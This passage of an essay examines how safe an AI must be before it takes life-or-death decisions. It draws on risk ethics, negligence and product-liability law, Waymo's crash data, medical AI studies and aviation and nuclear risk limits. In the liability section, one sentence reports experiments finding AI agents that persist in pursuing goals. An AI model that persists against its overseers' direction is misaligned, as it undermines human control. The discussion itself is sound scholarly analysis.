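### Minimizing expected harm

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. Hansson explains its appeal with seat belts. If 300 people a year would die on a region's roads with compulsory belts and 400 without, chance evens out over that many accidents, and making belts compulsory will save about 100 people a year. The AI in the example also sees many patients. By this rule the hospitals should use it for everyone, whether its errors fall at random or on the heart patients, because 40 is the lowest number in the table.

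Hansson's main objection is based on a case about a gas leak in a chemical factory. Only one person there can repair the leak, and that person would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion afterwards. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbors a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman goes in and 10 if the factory releases the gas, so under the rule he should be sent in. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

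A defender of the rule can borrow an argument from the economist John Harsanyi, who asked what rules people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 10,001 people in the story has about a 1-in-11,000 chance of dying if the repairman goes in, and about a 1-in-1,000 chance if the factory releases the gas, so anyone in that position would send the repairman.

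But real people know who they are, and the repairman could fairly complain that he never agreed to the lottery. Harsanyi's argument is most convincing when nobody knows who will be harmed, such as when the AI's errors are random. It gives a heart patient much less reason to accept ten times the risk.

The rule is also harder to justify for rare disasters. Hansson compares a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 50 people with a 1-in-10 chance of killing one. The first has half the expected deaths, but if the choice arises only once, there are no other outcomes to average it with, and he sees no compelling reason to choose by expected deaths. A government that applied the rule to thousands of such choices would save lives, but no number of other decisions would make up for a nuclear war.

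### A fair system of risks

Hansson starts from the premise that everyone has a right not to face risks that other people create, and he asks when something can override that right. He first considers allowing a risk only if it brings a greater benefit to the person who faces it. This rule would ban nearly all driving, since a pedestrian in Stockholm gains nothing from a stranger's trip. He therefore lets people trade risks, so you may endanger me by driving if I may do the same to you.

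People also need to trade risks of different kinds. You may live beside a factory whose products you never use, while the people who use them live beside a distant factory that makes things you buy. Hansson also requires these exchanges to be fair. Otherwise, a society could give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He concludes that we may expose a person to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage.

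If the AI's errors are random, it passes this test easily. Even the people it will kill had their risk cut by more than half, and nobody could have known who they would be. If the errors fall on the heart patients, the AI fails the test. The hospitals would have to explain to each of those patients why they should face ten times the danger to make others safer. They might be able to justify it if they gave these patients something in return, such as a new heart clinic that lowered their risk by more than the AI raised it.

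It is hard to decide what counts as one system. Heart patients lose if the system is the diagnostic AI, but nearly everyone gains if it is modern medicine, and a hospital could use that fact to excuse almost anything. Hansson's fairness condition partly solves this, because it entitles people to a fair share of the advantages, not just some advantage. He calls the rule preliminary and accepts that it needs to be more specific. For example, it doesn't settle how many extra deaths we should accept for the sake of fairness. Sparing the heart patients would mean six more deaths a year. Accepting that doesn't seem absurd to me, but it doesn't seem obviously right either. Accepting 600 would be very hard to defend.

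### Judging before or after the deaths

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism judges an act by whether one could justify it to each person on grounds that the person could not reasonably reject. It compares people's objections one at a time and doesn't normally add them up, so a million mild headaches can't outweigh one death. This would protect the repairman from a large number of trivial complaints, but it leaves open whether people may object to a risky act because of the risk they ran or because of the harm they suffered.

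In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view. On this view, each person's claim depends on what a policy can be expected to do for them before anyone knows who will die, and the right policy is the one that satisfies the strongest individual claim. On the *ex post* view, the people who die have an objection as strong as if their deaths had been certain, however small their risk was beforehand.

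Suppose the AI saved no lives but spared every resident several hours in a waiting room each year, and killed one person in a million at random. The *ex ante* view probably permits this, since people take larger risks for smaller conveniences whenever they drive across town to a better restaurant. The *ex post* view rules it out, because one person loses their life and nobody else has anything comparable at stake. The same reasoning rules out most driving. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as a dilemma. Contractualists who judge by actual outcomes can hardly justify the risks of most public policy, but if they judge by expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from cost-benefit analysis.

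The advice can differ, as the diagnostic AI example shows. If the AI's errors are random, using it improves everyone's prospects, so Frick's view favors it. On the *ex post* view, someone loses their life whether or not the AI is used, so the number of deaths has to break the tie. If the errors fall on the heart patients, the AI raises each one's risk by 9 in 10,000 and lowers everybody else's by only about 7 in 100,000. A heart patient's claim is then about 13 times as strong as any claim on the other side, so on Frick's view doctors should diagnose these patients. If the hospitals had to use the AI for everyone or for no one, Frick's view would imply not using it, and 60 more people would die each year.

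Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles of this kind either add up harms under another name or, if people applied them to ordinary risky conduct, would rule out all action. The second objection has some force. Moving a fire station into a crowded district might save many lives but raise the risk to a few outlying families by more than it lowered anyone else's. A contractualist can reply that we should judge policies together, since a family put at greater risk by the fire station's move may benefit from a new hospital. This reply is sensible and brings contractualism close to Hansson's view.

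On the *ex ante* view, whether a risk is acceptable also depends heavily on what people know. If the AI's victims seemed random but all carried an undiscovered gene, using the AI would be acceptable until somebody discovered the gene and unacceptable afterwards, although the same people would die either way. Defenders of the view can say that hospitals have to act on what they know, but they should add that hospitals have a duty to investigate whether some people are at greater risk.

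*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises the further objection that the *ex ante* view can't explain why anyone owes compensation to the victims of risky but useful practices. On that view, if the AI was a good bet for each of the ten people it killed, their families seem to have no complaint. Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that people suffer and the risks they live under. It may be simpler to use the risks to decide whether to switch the AI on and the harms to decide whom to compensate, which is roughly how some areas of law work.

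### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

In the law of negligence, people who injure others by failing to take reasonable care have to pay damages, even if they meant well. In 1837 an English court held a defendant to the standard of ordinary prudence even though he lacked normal intelligence. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later explained that a man born clumsy may not deserve blame, but his accidents hurt the people around him as much as careless ones would. An AI's good intentions would likewise not excuse its developer.

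The best-known account of reasonable care comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but the attendant who should have noticed the leak had been away for 21 hours. The judge, Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held the barge's owner partly responsible. He suggested that liability depends on whether

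$$B < P \times L,$$

where *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the size of the loss. If the precaution costs less than the expected loss, leaving it out is negligent.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million to prevent an accident that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening and would kill 50 people. If we value each life at $13 million, the accident would cause a loss of $650 million. The expected loss is therefore $65,000, and the formula doesn't require the precaution. If the accident would kill 50,000 people, the expected loss is $65 million and the formula clearly requires it. The expected loss equals the cost of the precaution at about 1,540 deaths.

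The result depends heavily on the numbers used. If the risk is 1 in 10,000 per year and the precaution lasts 31 years, the expected loss from the smaller accident rises to just over $2 million, and the developer should pay for the precaution. The estimate of *P* may also be wrong. If there is a 5% chance that the true risk is a thousand times higher, the expected loss is about $3.3 million. Hansson notes that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be the largest part of the risk. This concern is especially strong when an AI estimates its own error rate.

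The formula also leaves out who gains and who dies. It gives the same answer whether the 50 people are shareholders in the company or strangers who live next door. At these values, an accident that killed 50,000 people would cause a loss of $650 billion. Most companies couldn't pay that much, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter them far less than the formula implies.

Hand assigned no numbers in the barge case. He said that the danger varies with the weather and how crowded the harbor is, that custom may sometimes settle the matter, and that the attendant must not be confined to the barge. He used the formula to organize his judgment, which is probably its best use.

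### When care is no defense

Under strict liability, the company has to pay for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. This mainly changes who bears the cost when a reasonable risk turns out badly. In the example with 50 deaths, a company that thought only of money would still skip the $2 million precaution, because the expected payout is only $65,000. But if the accident happened, the company would have to compensate the 50 families, who would get nothing under a negligence rule.

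Most product liability is only partly strict, because the injured person has to show that the product was defective. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) takes this approach for products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble treats software developers as producers. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The EU has withdrawn a separate directive on AI liability, and Taylor Wessing's *New product liability risks for AI products* (2025) says this makes the 2024 directive more important.

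A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the ability to keep learning after release affects the product. A company can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

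The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which could be very hard with a neural network. The directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the injured person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

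It's unclear whether the families in the hospital example would win. A heart patient's family would have a fairly good argument, because courts must consider the specific needs of the people a product is intended for. If the errors were random, the developer could argue that an AI that cuts deaths by 60% is safer than anyone was entitled to expect. Under the directive, neither a fatal error nor a better average than doctors' is enough to settle whether the AI is defective.

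The directive also exempts some honest errors from liability. A company can avoid paying if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. Member states may remove this defense, but Covington (2025), in an August 2026 update, lists nine countries that have kept it, sometimes with exceptions, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft law leaves it out. A new kind of AI is especially likely to have defects that nobody could have discovered, and where the defense applies, the victims bear the loss.

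American negligence law has a similar problem with harms that nobody could foresee. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that a developer shouldn't escape liability just because the exact chain of events was new or obscure. This seems right, since Boeing could know that sensors fail without predicting which one would fail or when.

### A reasonable person or a reasonable machine?

In *The Reasonable Computer*, the law professor Ryan Abbott (2018) thinks strict liability can lead to more deaths. If a company pays for every crash its self-driving cars cause, while human drivers pay only for crashes caused by carelessness, the law discourages self-driving cars even when they are safer. He proposes that once a supplier proves its AI is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge the AI by negligence, asking whether what it did was careless, regardless of how well its developers designed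 it. The supplier would pay any damages.

This test would catch some mistakes that don't show up in averages. If a hospital AI with an excellent record killed a patient by misreading a label that any nurse could read, its supplier would be liable, because a reasonable person wouldn't have made that mistake. If a careful doctor might have made the same error, the family would get no compensation. Abbott accepts that victims would find it harder to recover money, but expects most people to prefer not being injured. That may be true of the public as a whole, but it doesn't help a family that has already lost someone.

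Abbott would eventually judge people by what a computer would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of someone driving at 40 miles per hour, and the car hits the child. If a self-driving car would have stopped in 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if no human could have stopped in time. The rule would apply only where using a computer was practical and affordable. Later AIs would face the same standard, so a developer whose AI was as good as last year's best might still be liable.

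*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) also emphasizes conduct, but for a different reason. It argues that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so the law should apply objective standards to the people and companies that build and use them. Nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a person with an AI. A hospital that owes its patients a doctor's level of care would still owe it after handing diagnosis to an AI.

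Ayres and Balkin differ from Abbott about where to look for fault. When a chatbot falsely accuses someone of crimes, they compare it to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, testing the system and adding safeguards. A developer who had done all this might escape liability for a foolish error that would be careless under Abbott's test. Abbott's approach is simpler for victims, who needn't reconstruct years of engineering decisions, but Ayres and Balkin's gives developers clearer guidance on what to do before anyone is hurt.

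Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law should sometimes treat an AI's conduct as intentional, partly because experiments have found AI agents that persist in pursuing goals. This could matter where the law punishes deliberate wrongs more heavily than careless ones. It wouldn't excuse a well-meaning but careless AI, since negligence doesn't depend on intent.

Comparing an AI with a person also requires deciding which situations to compare them in. Abbott imagines a self-driving car that is ten times safer than a human driver overall but only half as safe on ice. Under a rule based only on average safety, a person would be at fault for taking the wheel on an icy road, even though a human driver is safer there.

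## Is being safer than a human good enough?

Abbott's icy road poses a problem for the most common proposal, which is that an AI may take over a decision once it makes fewer serious mistakes than the people it replaces. The proposal is attractive because it seems odd to let people drive but ban a machine that drives better. Self-driving cars are the best way to test it because they make life-and-death decisions every day, and we have long records of how often people get the same decisions wrong.

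### The human record

People drive more safely than most of us would guess. US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. For someone who drives 13,000 miles a year, that rate works out to one death in about 7,000 years of driving.

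*Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) estimates that only about one driving decision in 10 billion kills someone, assuming that drivers make 100 decisions per mile. One commenter objected that few of those decisions are life-or-death, because a driver can usually correct a mistake with the next decision. Another gave some of the credit to the engineers who design roads and cars. Both objections seem right, but an AI still has to match the low death rate.

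Human drivers' safety record also changes over time. The US traffic death rate was 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021, so a car that only matched the average driver of that year would be 25% more dangerous than the average driver of 2025. The rate also varies by state. In 2025 it was 0.57 in Massachusetts and 1.52 in Mississippi.

### Waymo's record

The best evidence on self-driving cars comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares how many crashes they had, whoever was at fault, with how many human drivers would have had over the same distance on ordinary streets in the same areas.

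| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published figures. The confidence intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human rates as exact, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

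The method comes from peer-reviewed work by the company's researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into 11 types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer figures have the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of that kind where human drivers would have had 404.

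An outside study broadly agrees. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes the institute's study of crash reports from 2021 to 2024, which counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, chance alone means the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%.

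The result varied by city. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample there was small. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results are compatible because Waymo's counts injury crashes over a longer period, while the other includes dents. Streetsblog NYC (2026) also suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the 35% figure. Someone could truthfully call the cars either 35% or 90% safer in San Francisco.

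The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also objects that driverless taxis often travel empty, so they have nobody inside to injure. Waymo has a good answer, which is that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, but without this adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. Another limit is that the cars' safety record partly reflects human help, because remote staff advise them in confusing situations.

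The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles of driving. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, cars as dangerous as the average driver would have had a 5% chance of matching that record. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to test deaths separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. A car that has 95% fewer serious crashes very probably kills fewer people too, but it could still have a rare fault that is usually fatal when it occurs.

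### School buses and closed freeways

Waymo's cars also make basic mistakes. In Atlanta and Austin they drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025 and reported no collisions. In November 2026 federal investigators began examining whether the recall had worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place.

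Waymo's cars have had similar trouble on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall in 2026, after cars drove past signs closing the ramps. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymos later entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and that a driver filmed another trying to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Nobody was hurt on Highway 101, but California barred the cars from its freeways from 11 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that at the end of the month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they could enter closed freeway lanes and fail to stay stopped for police hand signals.

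These failures are consistent with the excellent crash figures. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, so the 95% reduction isn't evidence about freeway construction zones. The school bus incidents caused no reported collisions, so they don't appear in the comparison either. A regulator who asked only whether Waymo crashes less than people would have had little reason to act in either case, even though a later school bus incident might have injured a child.

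### Which human?

The average crash rate includes drunk, tired and texting drivers, who raise it a lot. Suppose ten people drive the same distance. Nine are careful and can each expect 0.5 crashes, while the tenth drives drunk and can expect 5.5. The average is 1, so nine of the ten are safer than average. A self-driving car that can expect 0.8 crashes is 20% safer than the average but 60% more dangerous than any of the careful drivers.

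Whether this car makes the roads safer depends on who uses it:

| Who switches to the car | Expected crashes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| All ten | 8 |
| Only the drunk driver | 5.3 |
| Only the nine careful drivers | 12.7 |

One reader of alyssavance's post thought the standard should be a rested driver who is paying attention, because nobody wants a car that is only safer than an average that includes many drunk drivers. Another replied that the average is the right standard, and that a robotaxi should be compared with the average taxi driver, who is probably sober. Cheap robotaxis might also attract people who would otherwise have driven home drunk. The rested, attentive driver is the better standard for a passenger choosing a ride, and the average driver is the better one for a city that wants fewer crashes.

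Waymo compares its cars with the average driver mainly because the data exist. Its engineers also test them against a model of a sober, attentive driver, but they can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. There are no good public figures for taxi drivers either. The closest available comparison is an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. This suggests that newer cars don't explain much of Waymo's advantage, but people who drive new cars aren't necessarily good drivers.

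The choice of comparison determines whether a system only slightly better than average passes, but it may not matter much for one as far ahead as Waymo. In the example, a car with 95% fewer crashes than average would have a tenth as many as a careful driver.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the country's roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The car in the example does not meet the first standard, even though crashes would fall by a fifth if everyone used it.

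The phrase also resembles the British test for careless driving, which is whether someone drove as a competent and careful driver would. Courts can apply that test to a single incident without knowing any crash rates. A regulator who read the Act in the same way could object to a car that drives through road closures, even if it hasn't hit anyone yet.

### Early deployment and public demands

A high safety standard can lead to more deaths if it delays a useful system. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made the best-known case for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared selling self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In their scenarios, waiting never reduced deaths over the long run. It made little difference in some scenarios, but in others it led to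 more than half a million additional deaths.

They argue that early cars save some lives while engineers improve them, and that releasing a better car later can't bring back the people who died in the meantime. But this argument holds only if early deployment doesn't delay the better cars. Suppose self-driving cars do a tenth of all US driving. At 10% safer they would save about 366 lives a year, and at 90% safer about 3,300. If a terrible early crash led to a ban that delayed the better cars by a little over a year, the delay would cancel ten years of early gains.

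Something like this happened to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. In 2023 one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. Waymo carried on, so one company's disaster doesn't necessarily stop the others.

The public seems to want far more than a 10% improvement. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed people in China and found that they would tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's injury crash rate is already about 5.6 times lower than that of human drivers, so Waymo may meet this standard for injuries, but it hasn't been shown to meet it for deaths.

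In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found similarly extreme demands in the United States and attributed them to two biases. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust a computer less than a person with an equally good record. The other is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that matches the average driver seems less safe to them than driving themselves.

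The second bias has some truth in it. In the example with ten drivers, nine really are better than average, and they would be right to refuse a car only 20% safer than the average. But the drunk driver, who most needs to switch, may also think he is one of the nine.

People have other good reasons to want a margin. The measured rate may be wrong, or it may come from easier roads than the ones the car will use next. A pedestrian may also reasonably ask more of a company that profits from the risk than of a neighbor who shares it. Streetsblog NYC considers human drivers far too low a standard, which is hard to dispute when they were involved in nearly all of those 36,640 deaths.

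None of these reasons justifies waiting for near perfection. If a car is reliably five times as safe as the people who would otherwise be driving, keeping it off the road until it is 50 times as safe would kill a lot of people. A clear margin over a careful driver seems about right to me, though I would ask for a larger one where the evidence is thin.

### Comparing AI with doctors

In medicine, the answer also depends heavily on which doctors the AI is compared with. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians* (Takita et al., 2025) combined 83 studies and found that AI models got 52% of diagnoses right on average. They did about as well as non-expert doctors but were about 16 percentage points less accurate than experts. A hospital could therefore accept or reject the same AI depending on whether a non-expert or an expert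 would otherwise see the patient.

Most of those models are now badly out of date. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested a newer system on difficult published cases. It diagnosed up to 85% of them correctly, while experienced doctors got 20%. But the doctors were not allowed to use colleagues, reference books or internet searches, so the test measured what they knew from memory better than how well they treat patients.

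Grawitch (2026) points out in *AI Performs Good Enough — Until You Need It to Be Right* that a trainee doctor's accuracy may be good enough for a simple diagnosis but not for a complicated one where missing a single detail could be serious. He also worries that AI sounds just as confident when it is wrong, and that patients often lack the knowledge to notice. Everyone on a ward knows who the trainees are and checks their work, but people can mistake a fluent AI for an expert.

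Average accuracy also doesn't measure how bad the errors are. Suppose a doctor gets 88 of 100 cases right, and one of the 12 errors could kill the patient. An AI that gets 92 right is more accurate, but if four of its eight errors could kill, it puts four times as many patients at risk of death.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu and colleagues (2025) directly measured the severity of errors made by 31 language models on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. The worst model's recommendations risked severe harm in about 22% of cases. Roughly three-quarters of the models' errors were omissions, such as failing to order a test the patient needed. Models' scores on standard medical tests predicted their safety only moderately well. The best models were still safer than the generalist doctors in the study, so a comparison of severe errors can favor AI.

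### Every copy has the same flaw

Even comparing severe errors with those of the right human misses the fact that a whole fleet can share the same fault. Human drivers have different bad habits, but all the Waymos in the November recalls needed the same corrections at the same time. If one car misreads a police officer's signal, the rest of the fleet may misread it too.

Suppose that in an ordinary year a fleet of self-driving cars saves 100 lives compared with human drivers, but each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty software update that kills 5,000 people before the company can stop it. The expected loss from bad updates is 50 lives a year, so on average the fleet is still safer than human drivers. But the fleet has about a 90% chance of going ten years without such an update, and its record would then show 100 lives saved a year, twice the expected average.

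A defender of the human standard can reply that sharing software also lets a company correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. The company can also send each update to 1% of the fleet first. In the example, this would reduce deaths from a bad update from 5,000 to about 50, as long as the fault appeared quickly. This reply is strong for ordinary faults but less convincing for a fault that appears only in an event like a major earthquake, because the update would pass its trial and reach every car. The correction must also work, which is the issue in the school bus investigation.

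### Different people get hurt

An AI can do less harm overall than humans and still leave one group worse off, like the heart patients whom the diagnostic AI tended to misread. Waymo's figures don't show this for pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, who all had at least 82% fewer injury crashes with Waymo than they would have had with human drivers.

The mix of crashes has changed, however. Rear-end crashes that cause injury fell by only 48%, so they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Streetsblog NYC reports that in the IIHS study Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than people did, so in most of these crashes another vehicle probably hit the Waymo. Rear-end crashes still pose less danger than before to people in both vehicles, but the risk has fallen less than for other kinds of crash.

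Road workers and schoolchildren may be less safe around the cars than around human drivers, given where the cars have made mistakes. There are too few of them in the crash data to change the average much, even if their risk doubled.

The obvious remedy is to require the AI to be safer for each identifiable group as well as overall. This works for large groups such as pedestrians, but three serious crashes are too few to show whether road workers, schoolchildren and wheelchair users are each safer than before. A regulator would have to look at how the cars behave around small groups without waiting for injuries.

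### Errors that people would not make

Some commenters on alyssavance's post argued that people and AI tend to make different kinds of mistakes, and that we have designed jobs around human mistakes. For instance, rumble strips wake a driver who is falling asleep, but they don't help a self-driving car that has misinterpreted a road closure. If we replace the driver and change nothing else, some of our protections will no longer match the dangers.

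One commenter added that we notice when an AI makes an error no person would make, but not when it avoids an error that people make all the time. A Waymo, for example, never gets drunk or looks down at a phone. Being killed by a strange mistake is no worse than being killed by a familiar one, so we should accept some strange mistakes if far fewer people die overall.

This reply is right about the deaths, but strange mistakes are also evidence about what else might go wrong. We can be fairly sure that someone who has driven well in a city for ten years will understand a closed freeway ramp. Waymo's city record was a much poorer guide to its performance on freeways. alyssavance feared that ordinary commercial engineering would produce AIs that are almost always safe but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. A good average rules out such failures only in the conditions where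 it was measured.

### Decisions nobody has made before

Unlike driving and diagnosis, some of the decisions that people might hand to an AGI have no human track record. For example, nobody has deliberately cooled the whole planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, so there is no human error rate for deciding when that is safe.

We could instead compare the AI with the alternative to using it, such as a vote by a panel of experts, a simple automatic rule, or doing nothing. This makes sense when the alternative has a track record. If an AI decides when to cut power to part of an electrical grid, engineers can compare it with the automatic switches that already do this. In the spraying example, scientists could estimate how many people extreme heat would kill if nobody acted, but they would have no record of how often the AI gets such decisions wrong.

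Being safer than the experts would also not be enough if the experts themselves were unreliable. Suppose a panel that approved the spraying would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the AI would have a 20% chance. Neither should start spraying, even though the AI is safer than the panel.

Waymo doesn't treat a lower crash rate than human drivers have as proof that its cars are safe enough. It uses the comparison to check how the cars have performed, and uses a separate process with its own acceptance criteria to decide whether to release new software. For a decision that no person has ever made, the acceptance criteria would have to include an acceptable chance of failure, and there would be no human failure rate to start from.

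## How low should the failure rate be when a mistake could kill many people?

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have had to set an acceptable chance of failure without a human failure rate for comparison, since no person could do what a reactor does. Their limits are a reasonable starting point for AI, but they differ a lot from one another and are easy to misread.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

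US regulations require any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on how to comply, takes this to mean an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. A failure that rare should never happen in the whole working life of all the airplanes of one type. Less serious failures may happen more often:

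| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the plane | About 1 in a billion |

Boeing's engineers classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major". On this scale, a major failure is allowed to happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, so misjudging how bad a failure would be can matter more than an error in calculating its probability.

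The limit applies to each kind of failure separately. If an airplane could fail catastrophically in 100 different ways and each just met the limit, a catastrophic failure would happen about once every 10 million flight-hours.

Besides meeting the number, manufacturers must ensure, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. In most cases, the FAA considers a calculation alone insufficient because the inputs are too uncertain, and it expects engineers to justify their assumptions. As Congress instructed, the 2024 version also emphasizes clear documentation of how systems fail and how long pilots take to respond.

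British nuclear regulators limit the yearly risk of death that a plant may pose to a member of the public. A risk above 1 in 10,000 a year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable" (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

Between the bounds, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains that ALARP is shorthand for a legal duty on all British employers. An operator can normally stop reducing the risk only when the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

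ALARP is stricter than Learned Hand's formula for negligence. In the earlier example of a $2 million precaution against a 1-in-10,000 accident, suppose the accident would kill 500 people. At $13 million a life, the expected loss is $650,000, so Hand's formula wouldn't require the precaution. ALARP probably would, because a cost about three times the benefit isn't obviously grossly disproportionate.

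Without something like ALARP, a developer whose AI only just met a numerical limit would have no reason to add a cheap check that could save more lives. Critics rightly call ALARP vague, and they also say that it makes people too cautious and holds back innovation.

### More deaths, lower frequency

A limit on each person's risk doesn't depend on how many people might die together. Regulators therefore often set a second limit for accidents that kill groups of people, and many of them use an F-N curve, which gives the highest acceptable frequency, *F*, of an accident that kills *N* people. A common form is

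$$F \times N^{\alpha} \le k,$$

where *k* sets the overall strictness and *α* sets how quickly the acceptable frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. Suppose a regulator tolerates an accident that kills 10 people if its chance is no more than 1 in 10,000 a year. The limits for larger accidents would then be:

| Deaths | Highest yearly chance if *α* = 1 | Highest yearly chance if *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
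| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 8 trillion | 1 in 6.4 sextillion |

When *α* is 1, every row allows one expected death per thousand years. When *α* is 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. A regulator might prefer the steeper curve because a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community. The argument against it is that dying in a large accident is no worse for the victim than dying in a small one. A country that followed the steeper curve would spend more to prevent one death in a dam burst than one death on the road, and more people would probably die in total.

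ONR applies a similar principle to radiation. One of its targets allows a person outside the site to receive up to 1 millisievert from a fault that occurs more than once in 1,000 years, but up to 100 millisieverts from one that occurs less than once in 10,000 years.

Regulators disagree widely about the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which it ranges from 1 in a million, under British limits on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, under Swiss limits on tunnels and fixed installations. The activities differ, but probably not enough to justify a 100,000-fold difference in the limits.

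Regulators agree more about the risk to an individual, for which many use a limit of 1 in a million a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that limit than it looks, because most of them seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries.

### One in a billion of what?

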